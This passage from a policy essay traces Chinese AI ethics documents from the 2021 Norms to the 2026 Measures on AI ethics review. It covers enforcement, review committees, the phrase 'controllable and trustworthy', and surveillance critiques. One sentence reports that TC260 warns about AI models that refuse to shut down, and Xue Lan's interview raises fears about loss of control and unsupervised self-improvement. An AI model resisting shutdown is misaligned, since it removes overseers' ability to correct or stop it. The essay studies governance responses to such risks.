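The essayists did not mention the committee's documents, but much of the documents' content was still in use elsewhere. On 19 May 2026 TC260, the same standards body, had released a guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications. Jiang and Shi's *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (2026) lists Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the guideline's drafters. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists nine principles. Several have close counterparts in the committee's texts, including human well-being, privacy, agile governance, and controllability and trustworthiness (glossed as "Control Remains with Humans").

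The guideline includes all three readings of "controllable". Developers should keep their systems transparent and traceable. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up ways to intervene in an emergency. Jiang and Shi also quote a demand to keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes, so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. The advice to users is newer: they should use AI in moderation and not let it replace real relationships. Guangming Daily had reported the same worry about robot companions in 2019. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) points out that the guideline creates no new rules, so companies are still only advised to guarantee the right to opt out.

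In his People's Daily interview at the end of July, Xue Lan also said that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems and must never delegate value judgements to them, according to Pekingnology's English version. Loss of control worries him more than misuse or AI's wider effects on society. In particular, he wants to prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it might become.

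Xue sees AI differently from Jiang Yong. He says people now often describe humans and AI as partners, a relationship in which humans are not AI's masters and AI must never become theirs. The interviewer pointed out that a partner is an agent in its own right and is not normally kept under control. Xue agreed that this would probably be a point of contention and repeated that humans must have ultimate control. Jiang avoids the problem by insisting that AI is only a tool, but that is harder to accept when TC260 is warning about models that refuse to shut down.

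Xue also spoke about control over companies, saying that society cannot let the developers of large models push it along without having a say in the direction. This is a stronger statement about companies than his two-wheels argument of 2021. The interview does not mention the 2019 Principles or the 2021 Norms, even when the interviewer asks who else has issued high-level declarations on AI.

On 30 November 2026, a subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee published the latest official text, a guideline on robot research for researchers to consult. In the guideline, People's Daily reported, "controllable" means that humans can intervene where necessary and have final control over what a robot decides and does, with safeguards that depend on how much harm it could cause. The guideline puts the guarantee of people's freedom to make their own decisions under "human-centred",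 whereas the expert committee had put it under controllability in 2021.

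## Whether the principles guide conduct or mainly serve publicity

Foreign critics' main complaint about the 2021 Norms matches Jiang Yong's remark that a principle restrains little until people can check and enforce it. CSET pointed out above its translation that the committee named no means of enforcement and no punishment. The OECD's *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, an entry in a database of national policies, makes the same point in nearly the same words, so the two count as one observation.

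A document without penalties can still change behaviour, for instance if companies follow it because they expect a law. Testing whether it has done so requires evidence of what companies and officials did. The most detailed attempt at this was published in 2021, a few months before the Norms, so it could cover only the 2019 Principles and similar texts.

### The case for scepticism

In the MERICS paper *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, Rebecca Arcesati argues that China's leaders treat national security and stability as the highest collective goods, above privacy, transparency and individual rights. She considers their concern for ethics real, even though it exists alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. In her account, the leadership sees no contradiction because it wants to protect the majority from harm while watching people it regards as a threat. If she is right,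 stricter enforcement of the 2019 Principles would do little for people the authorities never meant to protect.

Arcesati's most awkward example for the expert committee is Megvii, whose chief executive, Yin Qi, sat on it. Megvii's ethics committee was supposed to advise the company's board, using internal investigations and whistleblowers' reports. One foreign expert Megvii listed as a member said he had never joined, and Arcesati could not tell whether the ethics committee had changed anything. She also lists Megvii among several companies that other investigators had linked to software for tracking minorities. Uniview, a surveillance camera maker, also had an ethics code and panel, and cited them when an interviewer asked about its software for tracking Uighurs.

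The two other sectors she examined look better. In medicine she counted about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. But regulators treated medical AI as equipment and concentrated on data security and safety, which left bias largely unaddressed. Most developers were technology firms, which the existing medical ethics committees did not oversee, and some of those committees had no AI expertise. Officials seem to have become more careful about self-driving cars after a few fatal accidents in China and abroad, and in February 2020 the state planning agency lowered its earlier market-share targets. The accidents explain this change in conduct better than the principles do.

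Arcesati also reviewed Chinese journal articles published since 2017. Most discussed concepts or proposed rules, and few critically examined particular applications, so not many Chinese academics were checking what companies did.

Her evidence on surveillance comes from journalists, Human Rights Watch and IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry. Some of it appeared in April and May 2019, before the committee had issued anything. The reports on Alibaba's Uighur-detecting software and on surveillance projects that required such a feature appeared between November 2019 and December 2020, which suggests that the 2019 principle of fairness had not stopped the business. All of this evidence predates the 2021 Norms, so it cannot show whether they affected conduct.

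She warns that "human rights" in the 2019 Principles does not imply liberal democratic values. This warning fits the 2021 norms better, because only they use the standard Chinese term for human rights.

Arcesati also found cases in which behaviour changed, usually because the public was angry. In August 2019 the face-swapping app ZAO outraged users over privacy and copyright. Regulators told its parent company to take corrective action, and soon afterwards the authorities required online services to label audio and video made with deep learning. In Hangzhou, someone sued a wildlife park over facial recognition at its entrance and won. Arcesati does not trace either outcome to the 2019 Principles. The cases support Xue Lan's prediction of a public backlash, but they are little evidence that voluntary norms are the way to prevent one.

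### Principles first, rules later

Defenders of the principles usually argue that Chinese officials deliberately start with soft principles, watch how the technology develops, and write binding rules when a particular problem needs them. Li Keqiang, then premier, told a World Economic Forum meeting in 2018 that the government wanted to avoid "imposing a regulatory straitjacket right away". Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, call the approach "prudent but accommodative" and point to rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes and other synthetic content (2022) and generative AI (2023), all of which allow fines or other penalties. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned foreign commentators against dismissing such regulations as irrelevant, because the rules change how developers may build algorithms and what developers must disclose.

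The dates fit this defence only partly. The three sets of rules often take their legal basis from the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, which is older than both of the committee's documents, and from two laws of 2021 on personal information and data security. The personal information law was already close to completion when Arcesati was writing, so a binding privacy rule was on its way before the committee published its second voluntary document. The regulator issued the algorithm rules three months after the Norms and was probably already drafting them when the Norms came out. Officials often move from voluntary texts to binding ones, but this doesn't show that the committee's two documents led to the binding rules.

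Doubts about voluntary norms also exist within China. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, Zhu (2022) systematically reviewed Chinese academic writing and found that scholars seemed to prefer binding regulation to weak ethical guidelines.

Zeng Yi defended China's record in China Daily's global edition in November 2022, a week after China released a position paper on the ethical governance of AI. *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022) describes a system topped by national guidelines, which include the 2019 Principles, the 2021 Norms, and a 2022 opinion on science ethics from the central offices of the Party and the government. The next levels are laws on data, the internet regulator's rules on algorithms, and measures for particular uses, such as the Supreme People's Court's provisions on facial recognition. Zeng thinks principles, standards and laws should complement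 one another.

Zeng was describing the work of his own committee, and the newspaper stated his membership below the article. His list is good evidence that binding rules existed alongside the voluntary ones by 2022. He gives no example of a company that changed a product because of the Principles or the Norms, and he does not discuss police surveillance. The court's provisions apply to civil cases, so they are more useful to a customer in a dispute with a shop than to someone the police are tracking.

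Qiao-Franco and Zhu (2022), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice*, give an account of how voluntary texts might matter. They treat the people who make Chinese policy on AI ethics as a "community of practice", a group whose members learn from one another by working on shared problems. Their interpretive study examines how officials, academics and companies interact when making policy, and how ideas about ethical risk change in the process. They find that the group is relatively stable and that government actors cultivate and lead it.

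Arcesati describes much the same circle, also under government direction. Qiao-Franco and Zhu set out to explain where China's ethical ideas come from, not to measure whether anyone obeys them. If they are right, the Norms may have mattered less as instructions to companies than as agreed wording that the same circle could reuse when it wrote binding rules.

### One phrase from 2021 to 2026

The phrase "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) is a good test of whether the principles guide conduct. The committee made it the heading of the fourth basic norm in 2021. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules on AI ethics review, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) gives in English. The draft included the phrase both as a principle and as one of the things reviewers should examine.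 Both uses remained in the final 2026 Measures, which ten government departments issued in a document dated 20 March 2026 and made public in early April.

The final Measures resemble the Norms in more than one phrase. Article 3 of the Measures, in the Chinese text reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists seven principles. The first five, from human welfare to openness and transparency, are general principles for science. Chongqing's science and technology bureau had listed the same five, in the same order, in a December 2024 guideline that also covers medicine and animal experiments. The last two are 保护隐私安全 (protect privacy and security) and 确保可控可信 (ensure controllability and trustworthiness). The third and fourth basic norms in the Chinese text of the Norms have exactly these headings, in the same order.

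Coincidence is possible but not very likely. The drafters probably used the Norms, or another document that had borrowed from them. They could easily have obtained the text, because the Ministry of Science and Technology, under which the expert committee works, was one of the bodies behind the 2025 draft.

Yet the ministries did not cite the Norms. Article 1 of the Measures cites a law on scientific progress, the 2022 opinion on science ethics and the 2023 trial measures on ethics review, which cover every field of science. The industry ministry's explanation of the Measures also starts its account in 2022. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, published in Science and Technology Daily, Yao (2026) quoted the expert Wei Yiming, who praised the Measures for extending and refining the country's institutions for science ethics. Wei, too, was referring to the wider framework rather than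 the committee's work in particular.

Officials in Chongqing named the 2021 Norms among the bases of their guideline and copied the Norms' division of AI work into four parts. But in their review criteria they asked for "reliable" and "controllable" algorithms and did not use the phrase "controllable and trustworthy", which the ministries had used without citing the Norms.

What reviewers should look for under this heading also changed along the way.

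| Document | Place of the phrase | What comes under it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 Norms | Basic norm, article 3(4) | People decide for themselves and may decline a service, leave it or suspend the system; AI stays under human control |
| August 2025 draft | Principle in article 3; review criterion in article 15(2) | Robust design; users can control, guide and intervene in basic operations; continuous monitoring; prompt remedies in an emergency |
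| 2026 Measures | Principle in article 3; review criterion in article 15(3) | Whether the system is robust; whether users can control, guide and intervene in basic operations; whether plans exist for monitoring and emergencies |

The committee's documents give "controllable" three meanings, of which technical reliability gained most. Users keep some power over a system they are operating, but the criterion no longer includes the rights to decline AI and to withdraw from it. Someone who followed only the phrase would therefore overestimate how much of the 2021 norm survived.

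### Committees, reviews and penalties

The 2026 Measures add at least part of what CSET had found missing. The law firm Han Kun (2026) described them as turning abstract ethical principles into procedural thresholds that organisations can meet and others can verify. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), however, called the rules a "guideline".

Under article 9, universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must set up an ethics committee in line with the 2023 measures. The draft applied this requirement only to organisations "with the necessary prerequisites". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial translation, concludes that every such organisation now needs a committee. That is probably too broad, because article 12 directs applicants from organisations without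 a committee to an outside service centre, and Chongqing, working from the same 2023 measures, requires a committee only where research touches ethically sensitive fields.

The person in charge of a project must apply for review if the work may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The application covers the algorithm, data sources, expected users and a plan for handling risks. Reviewers then consider human welfare, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, accountability and privacy. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it. They must normally review an approved project again within a year, and can suspend or end it if the risks have changed.

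Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom the government convenes:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake

Article 26 contains a large exception. A project can skip the second review if it is already subject to the registration or approval rules for synthetic content, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and those rules include ethics. The industry ministry presents this as a way to lighten the burden on companies. The exception may well avoid pointless repetition, but it also means outside ethics experts may never see some of the AI products that people use most.

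The Measures contain no fines of their own. Under article 32, the authorities investigate violations and punish them under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The draft had named only the law on scientific progress. A company that skips a review may therefore face a penalty, but the other laws determine how large it is and perhaps whether there is one. This is still a real change from 2021, when the committee could only request compliance.

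The review requirement hardly addresses Arcesati's main objection. Article 9 names organisations that develop AI, and the police are not among them. A company that builds facial recognition for a police force would normally go first to its own committee, whose independence the company itself must guarantee, and surveillance as such is not on the list for a second review. Reviewers are also meant to protect public order. CSET's introduction to the draft goes further, describing the committees as guarding the "Communist Party-led social order", but this is CSET's interpretation and not the ministries' wording.

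It is also early to judge the effect on companies. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the industry ministry would first test the system in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI. The most useful evidence would be a count of the projects that committees refused or sent back. On Chongqing's annual form, committees report how many projects they reviewed under each procedure, how often they met and how many training sessions they held, but the form has no line for refusals. Committees keep records of individual decisions in their own files.

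### The press and the wording of rules

The repeated headings are decent evidence that the committee influenced the language of the 2026 Measures, but no evidence that newspaper coverage played a part. Ministries that wanted to reuse the Norms could read them directly. Guangming Daily's four essays on Xi's speech cannot have shaped the Measures, because the first appeared in July 2026, more than three months after the rules took effect.

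Coverage that appeared before a rule would be weak evidence that it shaped the rule, because the same authorities direct both. Under article 7 of the Measures, officials should guide the mass media to publicise AI ethics. The 2017 national plan had given the media the similar task of building a consensus around AI. If a ministry decides that AI should be "controllable", its lawyers may put the word in a regulation and editors may put it in a headline, and the headline may well appear first simply because it takes less time to write.

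The press might still have some effect. Matt Sheehan, in an essay for the think tank CIRSD, counts the media among the actors that signal and shape China's coming AI rules. Officials can learn from an article which arguments scholars accept, and an article can give a minor proposal a respectable platform. But someone who has only the published texts can't tell whether an article signalled a rule or helped shape it. That would require a drafter's account of what changed the wording, or a complaint, order and rule that followed one another as closely as they did in the ZAO affair.
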